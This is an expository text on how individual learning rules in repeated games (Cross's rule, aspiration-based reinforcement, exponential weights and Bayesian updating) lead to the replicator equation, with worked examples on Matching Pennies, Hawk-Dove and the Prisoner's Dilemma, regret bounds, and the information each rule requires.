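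Benaïm and Weibull describe the limit as reducing the size of the steps at the same rate as the rounds become more frequent. If the rounds did not become more frequent, the players would stay where they started in the limit, because their habits would barely change in each round. This only rescales time, and nobody has to play any faster. One unit of time in the replicator equation is 10 rounds for a learner with step size θ = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds for a learner with θ = 0.001. If the two players have different step sizes, the limit has the same form, but one player's equation runs faster than the other's.

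The step size θ and the payoff u enter Cross's rule only as the product θu, so shrinking every payoff has the same effect as shrinking the step. This is why Perepelitsa can describe the same result as a limit of small payoffs.

Bournez and Cohen, in *Stochastic Learning of Equilibria in Games*, extend the conclusion to games with any number of players and to a wide class of learning rules, with Cross's rule as their first example. They join the players' successive mixed strategies into a continuous path and prove that the whole path, not only its endpoint, converges to the solution of the equation. The result has become a standard tool in computer science, where researchers who study several learning programs in one environment call the rule "cross learning". Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, trace the formal connection between such programs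 and evolutionary game theory back to this result.

### Why the luck averages out

In any single round of the Matching Pennies example, chance has a larger effect than the average change. The matching player's probability of heads changes by about −0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.035.

Over many rounds, the expected change comes to outweigh luck. Expected changes in the same direction add up in proportion to the number of rounds n, while good and bad luck partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only in proportion to √n. One unit of time contains 1/θ rounds, and the luck in each has a size proportional to θ. The accumulated luck is therefore proportional to θ × √(1/θ) = √θ, which vanishes as θ shrinks, while the accumulated expected change stays about the same.

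If the matching player starts with a 0.6 probability of playing heads and the opponent starts with 0.3, the matching player's probability falls to about 0.49 after one unit of time under the replicator equation. The last column gives a rough estimate of how far from 0.49 an actual learner would typically be.

| Step size θ | Rounds in one unit of time | Typical distance from 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 |
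| 0.01 | 100 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.011 |

With θ = 0.1, the random variation over ten rounds is as large as the whole movement from 0.6 to 0.49, so the equation is a poor guide to any one pair of players, though it is a good one when θ = 0.001.

The argument also requires the opponent's strategy to stay nearly constant while the luck averages out. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that a learner may treat the other players as a fixed environment only while they are not changing, and that this assumption fails when everyone learns at once. A small step size avoids the problem because no probability can move by more than θ in one round. With θ = 0.00001, neither player's probabilities can change by more than 0.01 in 1,000 rounds. Over those rounds the opponent's mixed strategy is almost fixed, so each of the learner's moves earns, on average,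 close to its expected payoff. By the next 1,000 rounds both players' strategies have shifted slightly and the expected payoffs have changed with them, as they do from one step of the equation to the next.

The size of each update must also be proportional to the payoff, for the same reason that Schlag's imitators had to copy in proportion to payoff differences.

The two paths are harder to keep together over longer periods, because an early deviation changes the payoffs that drive later changes. Bournez and Cohen's bound on the gap between them contains the factor e^(Λt), where t is the time elapsed and Λ measures how strongly the rates of change respond to the current strategies. Guaranteeing the same accuracy over a longer period may therefore require a much smaller step size θ. Their bound is also proportional to θ, which is too optimistic in general, because chance alone produces deviations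 of order √θ.

### Locking in

The theorem fixes a length of time and then shrinks the step size. An actual player keeps playing with a fixed step size, and the long-run outcome can be quite different.

With all payoffs divided by 5, the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier gives each player 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Under the replicator equation, the probability of cooperating falls towards zero from any mixed starting point. But if two Cross learners both start by cooperating with probability 0.8 and happen to cooperate in the first round, both get 0.6, so each player's probability of defecting falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × (1 − 0.6θ). This makes another round of mutual cooperation more likely, and if it happens, the probability of defecting falls again by the same factor.

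With θ = 0.5, the probability of defecting runs 0.2, 0.14, 0.098, 0.069 and so on, falling so quickly that the chance that neither player ever defects is about 24 percent. For slower learners the chance is much smaller, about 1 in 1,150 with θ = 0.1 and less than 1 in 10³⁰ with θ = 0.01. These figures leave out pairs who defect a few times before they settle on cooperation for good, so the full chance of reaching lasting cooperation is higher.

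Such a pair never discovers that defection has a higher payoff, because the players stop trying it. They end up at a pure state that is not a Nash equilibrium. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, credit Börgers and Sarin with showing that learning with a constant step can lead to such states in games. They also report the economist Brian Arthur's finding that a person choosing alone may similarly settle on any of the inferior actions.

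*When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* studies one person choosing between two options, pictured as slot machines with different chances of paying out. The learner shifts towards a machine when it pays and does nothing when it doesn't, which is Cross's rule with payoffs of 1 and 0. The paper proves that with a constant step size, she has a positive probability of ending up on the worse machine for good, provided that machine pays at least sometimes. If the worse machine never pays, she always ends up on the better one, because nothing draws her to the other. Certain schedules of shrinking steps also remove the risk of settling on the worse machine.

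If every payoff in a game is positive, two Cross learners with a fixed step are certain to lock into some pair of pure moves eventually. Each player always has at least one move whose probability is no lower than one divided by the number of her moves. The chance that both players now make such a move and repeat it forever is small, but it never falls below a fixed positive number, whatever the history of play. Over endless play, such a run is therefore certain to start eventually.

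This does not contradict the theorem, because with small steps the players follow the replicator path closely for a long time. The rare run of luck that would take them elsewhere may take longer to occur than anyone will ever play. Izquierdo and colleagues take their names for these time scales from the economists Ken Binmore, Larry Samuelson and Richard Vaughan. In the medium run the players are still adjusting, in the long run they stay near the first equilibrium they reach, and in the ultralong run they end up where the random process finally takes them. The replicator equation describes the medium run and often the long run.

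In some games the equation remains a good approximation for longer. Near a strict Nash equilibrium, where each player's move is the only best reply to the other's, small deviations shrink quickly under the equation. Ianni, in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement*, shows that convergence this fast keeps the approximation error small over any span of time. This applies to two learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma who already defect most of the time.

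### Why payoffs must lie between 0 and 1

Cross's rule can produce impossible probabilities when payoffs are negative. Suppose a player with θ = 0.1 makes a move that had probability 0.05 and receives −1. The rule would change the probability to 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.95 = −0.045. Payoffs well above 1 can make θu exceed 1, which would push the probability above 1.

We can fit any finite payoff table into the range by adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs and then dividing by a positive number. In the replicator equation, this changes only how fast that player's strategy moves. In the Matching Pennies check, replacing payoffs of 1 and −1 with 1 and 0 halved the speed.

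Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the equation unchanged but can change the long-run behavior of the random process behind it. In one version of Matching Pennies, a win pays 0.5 and a loss 0; in another, a win pays 1 and a loss 0.5. With the starting probabilities and step size used above, the expected change in the matching player's probability of heads is −0.0048 in both. When a loss pays 0, the losing player's habits do not change, so she keeps trying her other move at the same rate and the pair never locks in. When a loss pays 0.5, even losing strengthens the habit that led to it. Because all the payoffs are then positive, the pair must eventually lock in, after which one player loses every round.

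The choice of zero on the payoff scale matters under Cross's rule, because a payoff of zero leaves the player's strategy unchanged and any higher payoff makes the player more likely to repeat the move. The rule leaves out the second half of Thorndike's law, which concerns discomfort, so even the worst payoff in the table does not make a player less likely to repeat the move.

### Payoffs that disappoint

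Bush and Mosteller's theory allowed for discouragement, and a common way to bring it back is to give the player an aspiration level, a payoff she regards as satisfactory. If she receives more than that, the move she made becomes more likely, as before, and if she receives less, it becomes less likely. To keep the probabilities valid, the size of a decrease has to depend on the move's current probability. When a payoff falls short of the aspiration level by d, the probability p of the move she made drops by θdp, and if there are only two moves, the other gains the same amount.

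Working through the cases for two moves, as in the derivation above, gives a formula with a familiar part and a new one. Let x be the probability of move 1, let π₁ and π₂ be the expected payoffs of the moves, and let D be the player's average shortfall, which counts a satisfactory round as a shortfall of 0. Then

expected change in x = θ [ x(1 − x)(π₁ − π₂) + (1 − 2x)D ].

The first term is the replicator equation for two moves. The second pulls x towards one half, and the pull is stronger when the player is disappointed more often or more severely. It arises because a disappointed player becomes less likely to repeat the move she has just made, which is usually the one she makes most often. If the aspiration level is no higher than the worst payoff, D is 0 and only the replicator term remains.

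The working-paper version of Börgers and Sarin's article covers this more general setting. It gives conditions under which the learning model still leads to the replicator equation. It reports that when these conditions fail, the replicator process remains an important part of the limit, but a second effect, which they call "probability matching", also enters. People match probabilities when they choose an action as often as it turns out to be the best one, even though they would earn more by always choosing the action that is most often best. According to *Probability matching and reinforcement learning*, psychologists and experimental economists have observed this behavior repeatedly.

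A simple case shows how aspirations produce exact matching. Suppose that the matching player in Matching Pennies gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and aspires to 0.5, while the opponent shows heads 70 percent of the time and never learns. If the opponent shows heads and she has also played heads, the win exceeds her aspiration by 0.5, and her probability of heads rises from x by 0.5θ(1 − x). If she has played tails, the loss falls short by 0.5. Her probability of tails, which is 1 − x, then drops by 0.5θ(1 − x), and her probability of heads rises by the same amount as if she had won. Whatever she plays, then, she shifts towards the coin that the opponent has just shown, and the expected change in x works out as

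0.5θ(0.7 − x).

Her probability of heads settles around 0.7, the frequency with which her opponent plays heads. She wins 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A Cross learner with a small step would almost certainly drift towards playing heads every time and win 70 percent. The aspiring player's x stays close to 0.7 if her step is small but keeps bouncing around it if her step is large. *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* makes the same distinction. If learning is slow enough, the matching appears in the player's choice probabilities as well as in how often she makes each choice.

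Aspirations can also change where two learners end up. Izquierdo and colleagues study a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Both players aspire to 2, and the model divides each payoff's distance from 2 by the largest such distance. If both cooperate with the same probability p, the replicator term lowers p, as it would for Cross learners. The disappointment term raises p towards one half, because mutual defectors and lone cooperators both get less than the 2 they aspire to. The two terms cancel when p is about 0.37.

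This balance can be temporary. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, and Izquierdo and colleagues report that the pair will eventually lock into it with certainty. How long this takes depends heavily on the step size, which they call the learning rate. In their simulations, both players start by cooperating half the time. With a rate of 1/2, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With a rate of 1/16, the probabilities of cooperating were still clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds. If the players sometimes make a move by mistake, cooperation never becomes permanent, because a single accidental defection rewards the defector and hurts the other player, making both less likely to cooperate.

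A player whose aspiration level never changes can end up dissatisfied with every move. If she aspires to 0.9 and her best move never pays more than 0.7, she will keep abandoning it. *Naïve Reinforcement Learning With Endogenous Aspirations* (2000) lets the aspiration level move over time towards the payoffs she receives. It finds that this may improve her long-run results by preventing such dissatisfaction, but that the moving aspiration level also creates probability matching, so she persistently falls short of the highest expected payoff. The Matching Pennies example suggests why. An aspiration level that follows the average payoff will lie between 0 and 1, so even a player who has found the better coin and sticks to it will be disappointed whenever she loses.

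## Learning from the payoffs of every move: exponential weights and Bayesian updating

A player who follows Cross's rule learns only from the move she has just made, but she can often work out what her other moves would have earned. If she plays hawk against a dove and knows the payoff table, she knows that hawk earned her 2 and that dove would have earned her 1. Exponential weights, a learning rule from computer science, uses both payoffs. It also leads to the replicator equation, and deriving the equation this way makes several of its properties easy to prove.

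### A score for every move

The player keeps a score Uᵢ for each move i. After every round she adds what the move earned, or what it would have earned against her opponent's actual move. In the next round she makes move i with probability

xᵢ = e^(ΓUᵢ) / [ e^(ΓU₁) + … + e^(ΓUₙ) ].

The choice intensity Γ is a positive number that sets how strongly her choices depend on the scores. If Γ is close to zero, she chooses almost evenly among her moves, whatever their scores. If Γ is very large, she nearly always makes the move with the highest score.

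According to *A continuous-time approach to online optimization* (2014), Littlestone and Warmuth, and independently Vovk, introduced the rule for making a long series of decisions. *The Emergence of Rational Behavior in the Presence of Stochastic Perturbations* (Mertikopoulos and Moustakas, 2010) uses it to model people who play a game repeatedly and track how each of their strategies performs.

Suppose a Hawk-Dove player with Γ = 0.5 starts with both scores at zero, and her opponent plays dove, dove, hawk, dove, dove. With the payoffs used earlier, hawk earns 2 against dove and −1 against hawk, while dove earns 1 against dove and 0 against hawk.

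| Round | Opponent's move | Hawk's score after the round | Dove's score after the round | Probability of hawk in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Dove | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | Dove | 4 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | Hawk | 3 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 4 | Dove | 5 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | Dove | 7 | 4 | 0.82 |

After the first round, for instance, the probability of hawk is e^1 / (e^1 + e^0.5) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.65) = 0.62. The table leaves out her own moves because they don't affect the scores, which would be the same if she had played dove in all five rounds and earned 4.

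Learning from the payoffs of every move prevents players from locking into permanent cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as two Cross learners can. Under exponential weights, the score of defection rises faster than the score of cooperation even if nobody defects. With all payoffs divided by 5, as before, defection gains 0.4 on cooperation in each round the opponent cooperates and 0.2 in each round the opponent defects. A player with Γ = 0.5 who starts out cooperating with probability 0.8 will cooperate with a probability between 0.07 and 0.35 after 20 rounds, whatever either player does in those rounds.

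### From scores to the replicator equation

In continuous time, the score of move i grows at a rate equal to its expected payoff, so dUᵢ/dt = (Ay)ᵢ. Let Wᵢ = e^(ΓUᵢ) be the weight of move i, and let W be the sum of all the weights. Because the score is in the exponent, each weight grows in proportion to itself:

dWᵢ/dt = Γ(Ay)ᵢWᵢ.

Since Wᵢ = xᵢW, adding these rates over all moves gives dW/dt = Γ(x·Ay)W. The share xᵢ = Wᵢ/W then changes at the rate

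dxᵢ/dt = (dWᵢ/dt)/W − xᵢ(dW/dt)/W = Γxᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ].

This is the replicator equation, running Γ times as fast. If the two players have different choice intensities, each player's equation runs at its own speed.

The weight Wᵢ behaves exactly like the number of animals of one type in Taylor and Jonker's derivation, so we can treat it as the number of copies of idea i in the player's mind. Exponential weights are closer to the biological process than Cross's rule, under which an idea multiplies only when the player acts on it. With exponential weights, every idea multiplies in every round, and the factor xᵢ appears because each existing copy produces new ones.

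This result depends on the exponential. Suppose the player instead made each move with probability proportional to the score itself, and one move earned 3 in every round while the other earned 1. The scores would stay in the ratio three to one, so she would keep making the worse move a quarter of the time. With exponentials, the ratio of the better move's probability to the worse move's grows by a factor of e^(2Γ) in each round, so the probability of the worse move goes to zero.

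When play proceeds in separate rounds, the player can skip the scores and update her probabilities directly. She multiplies the probability of each move by e^(Γ × payoff) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Taylor and Jonker's version for separate generations multiplies by (1 + payoff) instead. Avramopoulos (2014), in *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games*, obtains a version of theirs from exponential weights by replacing e^z with 1 + z, which is accurate when Γ is small. (When Γ is large, exponential weights can behave chaotically.)

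Unlike Taylor and Jonker's version, exponential weights stay the same if a constant is added to every payoff, even when play happens in separate rounds, because the common factor cancels when the player rescales the weights.

A player who sees only her opponent's actual moves is still affected by luck, but less than a Cross learner is. In the earlier Matching Pennies check, the change in the matching player's probability of heads had a standard deviation of 0.035 under Cross's rule. Under exponential weights with Γ = 0.1, the average change is the same but the standard deviation is 0.022, because her own choice of move no longer affects what she learns and only her opponent's choice adds noise.

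### Only the totals matter

The current mixed strategy depends on the past only through the scores. In the table above, any other order of four doves and one hawk would also have brought the probability of hawk to 0.82. (If the opponent reacts to what she does, a different start might have led to different moves later, but two records with the same totals always lead to the same strategy.)

Under Cross's rule the order does matter. Suppose a player has two moves, starts with equal probabilities and uses a step size of 0.5. If she plays move 1 and then move 2, and earns 1 each time, her probability of move 1 ends at 0.375. In the opposite order it ends at 0.625, because the latest success counts most. With a step size of 0.01 the two results are 0.49995 and 0.50005. The effect of order disappears as the steps shrink, which is why Cross's rule can lead to an equation in which order doesn't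 matter.

Giving every round the same weight makes the player slow to adapt when the opponent changes. Suppose an opponent plays dove for 100 rounds and then switches permanently to hawk. Hawk's score is 100 points ahead of dove's at the switch, and the lead shrinks by one point per round, so the player needs another 100 rounds to return to even odds. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) describes a variant in which old payoffs gradually fade from the scores.

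Adding up payoffs also makes the learner robust to random shocks. Without shocks, if one move dominates another by at least δ, its lead in score grows by at least δ per unit of time, and the ratio of the worse move's probability to the better one's shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Γδt). Random shocks to the payoffs add up to something of order √t over a long time t, while the better move's lead grows in proportion to t. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas prove that the probability of playing a dominated move goes to zero however strong the shocks are.

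They contrast this with models in which shocks directly affect the numbers of animals. In those models, they report, Cabrales could guarantee the extinction of dominated strategies only if the shocks were small enough. The difference arises because fluctuation itself reduces long-run growth. A type that doubles in good years and halves in equally frequent bad ones has no long-run growth, although its average yearly growth factor is 1.25. Fluctuation does not reduce a score in this way, because a good round and an equally bad one cancel.

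### Regret never exceeds ln n

Dividing the replicator equation by xᵢ gives the growth rate of the logarithm of a share. With Γ = 1,

d(ln xᵢ)/dt = (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay.

The right-hand side is the move's excess payoff, its own payoff minus the player's average. Adding it up from time 0 to time T gives what the player would have earned by always making move i, minus what she did earn. Theorists call this difference her regret for move i, so

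regret for move i = ln xᵢ(T) − ln xᵢ(0) ≤ −ln xᵢ(0) = ln n,

where the inequality holds because no probability exceeds one, and the last step assumes that she started with probability 1/n on each of her n moves. With another choice intensity the bound is ln n / Γ. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) gives essentially this argument, and Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024), in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, call the bound a "remarkable regret guarantee" that has made exponential weights the standard method for learning without regret.

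The bound does not depend on T, so the player's average shortfall per unit of time falls to zero as T grows. The bound is also small, at 0.69 for two moves and 6.9 for a thousand. It holds against any opponent, because the derivation assumes nothing about where the payoffs come from. Sorin's *Replicator Dynamics* (2020) accordingly studies a "unilateral version" of the equation and connects it with online learning.

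The constant ln n cannot be smaller, because if one move is always better than the rest, its share approaches one and the player's regret relative to that move approaches ln n.

When play proceeds in rounds, the player must choose her probabilities before she sees the opponent's next move, which lowers her expected earnings. In the Hawk-Dove table, always playing hawk would have earned 7. The learner's expected earnings were about 5.74, so her regret for hawk was 1.26. The continuous-time formula gives a regret of ln(0.82/0.50)/0.5, or about 0.98.

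*Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) reports a bound for separate rounds with two parts,

regret ≤ (ln n)/Γ + ΓT/2,

where T is now the number of rounds and payoffs lie in a suitable fixed range. A small Γ makes the first part large, because the player is slow to favour the better moves. A large Γ makes the second part large, because she overreacts to each round. The best compromise is Γ = √(2 ln n / T), which gives a bound of √(2T ln n). For two moves this is about 37 over 1,000 rounds and 372 over 100,000, or 0.037 and 0.0037 per round. For every learning rule there are sequences of payoffs that cause regret of this order, so no rule can do much better in the worst case.

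To choose this Γ, the player has to know in advance how long the game will last. *A continuous-time approach to online optimization* shows that she can avoid this by reducing Γ in proportion to 1 over the square root of the round number, which gives a slightly weaker bound that holds at all times. The paper derives such results from the continuous case, following *Exponential weight algorithm in continuous time* (Sorin, 2007), which proves that a continuous-time version is consistent and deduces the discrete results from that.

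### What a regret bound leaves open

Regret compares the player's earnings with what a fixed move would have earned against the moves her opponent actually made. It doesn't account for how the opponent would have responded to that fixed move. Two players who always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma have no regret, although each earns 1 per round and would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. Two players who always cooperate each have a regret of 2 per round, even if any defection would have ended the cooperation for good.

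Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, show that players can also have no regret while playing only strictly dominated moves. Suppose two friends try to meet every day, at a café or in a park. Meeting is worth 1 to each. Each can walk or take a bus, and the bus is always better by 0.1, so walking to either place is strictly dominated by taking the bus there. The friends alternate between the café and the park, always walk, and always meet, so each earns 1 a day. Neither has any regret, because taking the bus to the same place every day would earn only 0.6, as the other friend would be there only half the time.

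Friends who followed exponential weights would not keep walking, because the score of "café by bus" gains 0.1 a day on "café on foot" whatever the other friend does. The elimination of dominated moves is therefore a property of the replicator equation that the regret bound alone does not imply.

### Ideas as hypotheses

The ideas in a mind can also be hypotheses, with their shares as degrees of belief. Bayes's rule says how such beliefs should respond to evidence. If xᵢ is the current belief in hypothesis i, and Lᵢ is its likelihood, meaning the probability it gave to what has just been observed, then

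new belief in i = xᵢLᵢ / (x₁L₁ + … + xₙLₙ).

In Bayesian updating, belief in a hypothesis grows if that hypothesis gave the observation a higher probability than the hypotheses did on average. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, and Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, independently pointed out that this update is the discrete replicator equation with likelihood in place of fitness.

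Bayesian updating matches exponential weights exactly if the payoff of a hypothesis is its log-likelihood, ln Lᵢ, and Γ = 1. The rule then multiplies each share by e^(ln Lᵢ) = Lᵢ and rescales. The score of a hypothesis is the sum of its log-likelihoods over all observations so far.

Suppose a player in Matching Pennies thinks it equally likely that her opponent shows heads 70 percent of the time or half the time. He shows heads, heads, tails. This sequence has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 under the second. She now gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.147 / (0.147 + 0.125) = 0.54, and would do the same if the tails had come first.

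Other properties of the replicator equation also have Bayesian counterparts. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero can never gain any, just as an extinct idea cannot return. The regret bound carries over to prediction, where it holds exactly even in separate rounds. If a believer starts with equal probability on each of n hypotheses, the probability she gives to the whole record is the average of its probabilities under those hypotheses, so it is at least 1/n of the highest. Her log probability is therefore at most ln n below that of the best hypothesis. Separate rounds add no extra regret because she can predict with a blend of all her hypotheses, whereas a player in a game has to pick one move.

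Shalizi used the analogy to study believers whose hypotheses are all wrong. Under certain conditions, their beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth, and the share of any clearly worse hypothesis shrinks exponentially at a rate that depends on how much worse it is. He notes that nearly all his main results would also hold for multiplicative updating with some other measure of success, if the average result of each hypothesis settles down. A game against another learner may not meet this condition.

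### Bayes's rule is the special case

Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as an "extra simple case" of the replicator equation, because the likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on how many people already believe it, or how strongly one person does. An animal's fitness, however, may depend on how common each type is, as it does for hawks and doves. Harper and *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) also treat the replicator equation as more general.

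Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, warns that despite the equivalence, many systems that follow the replicator equation have nothing to do with inference. The equation describes anything that grows in proportion to its size and is then rescaled. He adds that the analogy fails once mutation is included, because the equation then no longer has the form of a Bayesian update. The same should apply to a player who occasionally tries a move at random.

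A further difficulty arises when both players are learning, because each responds to the other. If a player treats payoffs as evidence, her current beliefs affect the evidence she sees next.

### When payoffs can be log-likelihoods

The shares of moves could still be beliefs if each move corresponded to a hypothesis about the opponent. Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Nihat Ay and Michael Harré work out which games allow this in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*. They look for hypotheses such that the payoff aᵢₖ equals the logarithm of the probability that hypothesis i gives to the opponent's move k, up to a constant for each column of the payoff table. Adding such constants leaves the dynamics unchanged.

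Hawk-Dove passes the test. With Γ = 0.5, hawk's payoffs count as −0.5 against a hawk and 1 against a dove, and dove's count as 0 and 0.5. If we subtract 0.474 from the opposing-hawk column and 1.474 from the opposing-dove column, the exponentials of the entries become probabilities.

| | Probability that the opponent plays hawk | Probability that the opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hypothesis for the move "hawk"** | 0.38 | 0.62 |
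| **Hypothesis for the move "dove"** | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Each move corresponds to the kind of opponent against whom it does well. We can now read the earlier table of scores as a record of the player's beliefs. After five rounds, she is 82 percent confident that her opponent plays dove 62 percent of the time, and she plays hawk with probability 0.82.

The Prisoner's Dilemma fails the test. Defection earns more than cooperation against both of the opponent's moves, so the hypothesis for defection would have to give each of those moves a higher probability than the hypothesis for cooperation does. That is impossible, because the probabilities in each hypothesis must sum to one. The same argument excludes any game in which one of the player's moves weakly dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good against every opposing move and better against at least one.

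For a player with only two moves, this is the only obstacle. If each move is better against some opposing move, we can choose a positive weight for each column, multiply the exponentials of the payoffs by these weights, and add up each row. Putting most of the weight where move 1 does better makes its row larger, and putting most of it where move 2 does better makes the other row larger. Somewhere in between the two sums are equal, and rescaling the weights makes both equal to one. Ordinary payoffs for two moves can therefore be log-likelihoods if and only if neither move weakly dominates the other. (Two moves with identical payoffs also pass, since they can share one hypothesis.)

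With three or more moves, the condition is stricter. No mixed strategy may weakly dominate another after we replace every payoff in the table with its exponential. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give this example of a game that has no dominated strategy but still fails this condition.

| | Opponent's move 1 | Opponent's move 2 | Opponent's move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Move 1** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Move 2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
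| **Move 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every column, the payoff of move 3 is the average of the payoffs of moves 1 and 2. If payoffs are logarithms of probabilities, the probabilities under hypothesis 3 must be the geometric means of those under hypotheses 1 and 2. But the geometric means of two different probability distributions sum to less than one, so hypothesis 3 cannot define a probability distribution.

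Almost every game in which the player has more moves than her opponent also fails. With three moves against two, for example, three row sums must equal one, but only two column weights can be adjusted.

All these results require the hypotheses to give probability only to the opponent's moves. If they may also give probability to an event that never happens, Bayes's rule can reproduce exponential weights in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, the hypothesis for defection could give a probability of one half to each of the opponent's moves, while the hypothesis for cooperation gave 0.07 to cooperation, 0.18 to defection and the remaining 0.75 to the event that never happens. The ratios of these probabilities then match the payoff differences. But a player would have no reason to take the hypothesis for cooperation seriously.

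### A payoff that makes cooperation win

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study a different payoff, proposed by Ay and Ionas Erb in 2005, that has a Bayesian reading in every game. It replaces the expected payoff of move i, which is aᵢ₁y₁ + … + aᵢₘyₘ, with

aᵢ₁ ln y₁ + … + aᵢₘ ln yₘ.

They present it as a model of planning, in which a player simulates both sides of the game in her head before anyone moves. They treat the payoffs in each row as a record of how often the opponent made each move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row for cooperation, 3 and 0, represents three cooperations and no defections by the opponent, and the row for defection, 5 and 1, represents five cooperations and one defection. The logarithmic payoff of a row is the log-likelihood of its record, given the opponent's mixed strategy.

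If the opponent cooperates half the time, the first record has probability (1/2)³ = 1/8 and the second (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, so cooperation gains on defection. The same happens for any mixed strategy of the opponent, so both players end up cooperating. The second record is always less likely because it contains everything in the first plus three more uncertain events.

The logarithmic payoff always favours the dominated move, because a move that pays more against everything the opponent might do corresponds to a longer record, and longer records are less likely. In the Harmony game, where cooperation is dominant, two players who learn from this payoff end up in mutual defection, so the result has nothing to do with the benefits of cooperation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a strictly dominant strategy dies out under this payoff in every two-player game, and they warn against assuming that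 the Bayesian version is better just because it is Bayesian.

The result also depends on how one counts records. The formula above gives the probability of the events in one order, but five cooperations and one defection can occur in six orders. When all the orders are counted, cooperation stays ahead for every strategy of the opponent with the payoffs used here. But if every payoff is first raised by 20, defection is ahead for some strategies of the opponent. Adding a constant to every payoff should make no difference to a player, so a conclusion that depends on that constant is hard to trust.

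In games without a dominant strategy, the logarithmic payoff usually moves the rest points without changing the overall pattern. In a Stag Hunt, a player who hunts a stag earns 5 if the other player joins in and nothing otherwise, while hunting a hare always earns 3. With ordinary payoffs, hunting the stag earns more on average when the other player hunts it with a probability above 0.6. With logarithmic payoffs, the threshold is 0.43. The new rest point is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and a player who followed the logarithmic payoff would hunt the stag when that probability is between 0.43 and 0.6, even though the hare earns more on average. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave open whether any practical learning algorithm behaves this way.

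### In what sense replicator learning is Bayesian

Every Bayesian updater is a replicator learner whose payoffs are log-likelihoods, but players in games who use replicator learning can be accurately described as Bayesian only for some payoff tables. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection gains whatever the opponent does, so a player who shifts towards it is not drawing a conclusion about her opponent. She is adding up payoffs, and the dominance result shows that these sums cannot, in general, be evidence about what the other player will do.

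Where the Bayesian reading works, it describes how the player updates but not how she chooses. In the Hawk-Dove example, the player who is 82 percent confident in the first hypothesis should expect her opponent to play dove with probability 0.82 × 0.62 + 0.18 × 0.38, or about 0.58. Hawk is the better move whenever that probability exceeds one half, so a Bayesian maximizing her expected payoff would play hawk every time. The replicator learner plays dove in 18 percent of rounds, as if in each round she picked one of her two hypotheses at random, according to her confidence in each, and acted as though it were true.

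## What the player must observe and remember

The replicator equation contains the expected payoff of every move against the opponent's mixed strategy. A player never sees these expected payoffs, only the moves and payoffs of each round, and she has to rely on what she remembers of them. The learning rules that lead to the equation make up for the missing information in different ways, so a rule that suits one situation may be impossible to follow in another.

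### What each rule needs

Cross's rule requires the player to observe and remember the least. She observes her move and its payoff, and she stores only her current probabilities of choosing each move. She doesn't need to know the payoff table, what her opponent did, or even that she has an opponent.

Exponential weights also requires the payoffs of the moves the player didn't make. She can look these up if she knows her own payoff table and sees her opponent's move. Occasionally she can learn them without the table. For example, a driver who chooses between two roads each morning experiences only the delay on her own road, but the radio may report the delay on the other.

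Three more rules belong in the comparison. Sato-Crutchfield learning is exponential weights with scores that fade over time. In Q-learning, from computer science, the player keeps an estimate of each move's payoff. Under the Roth-Erev rule, from experimental economics, the player adds up her past payoffs from each move and plays each move with probability proportional to its total.

| Rule | What the player observes | What she stores |
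|---|---|---|
| Cross's rule | Her own move and its payoff | Her current probabilities |
| Roth-Erev rule | Her own move and its payoff | The total each move has earned |
| Q-learning | Her own move and its payoff | An estimate of each move's payoff |
| Exponential weights | What every move earned or would have earned | A score for each move |
| Sato-Crutchfield learning | What every move earned or would have earned, averaged over many rounds | A fading score for each move |

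Each rule requires the player to store only one number per move, however long the game has lasted. Under exponential weights, the player could store her probabilities instead of the scores, because the difference between two scores is ln(xᵢ/xⱼ)/Γ and only differences affect her choices. This doesn't work for the Roth-Erev rule, because totals of 6 and 4 give the same probabilities as totals of 600 and 400, but a new payoff of 1 changes the probabilities much more in the first case.

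### Nobody needs the opponent's payoffs

None of these rules uses the other player's payoffs. In the two-sided replicator equation, the second player's payoffs bᵢⱼ appear only in the second player's half. They affect the first player only through the moves they lead the second player to make. Game theorists call such a rule uncoupled. *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games* (Bauer, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more strictly, for rules that don't observe the other players' moves either. Cross's rule, the Roth-Erev rule and Q-learning meet this stricter definition too.

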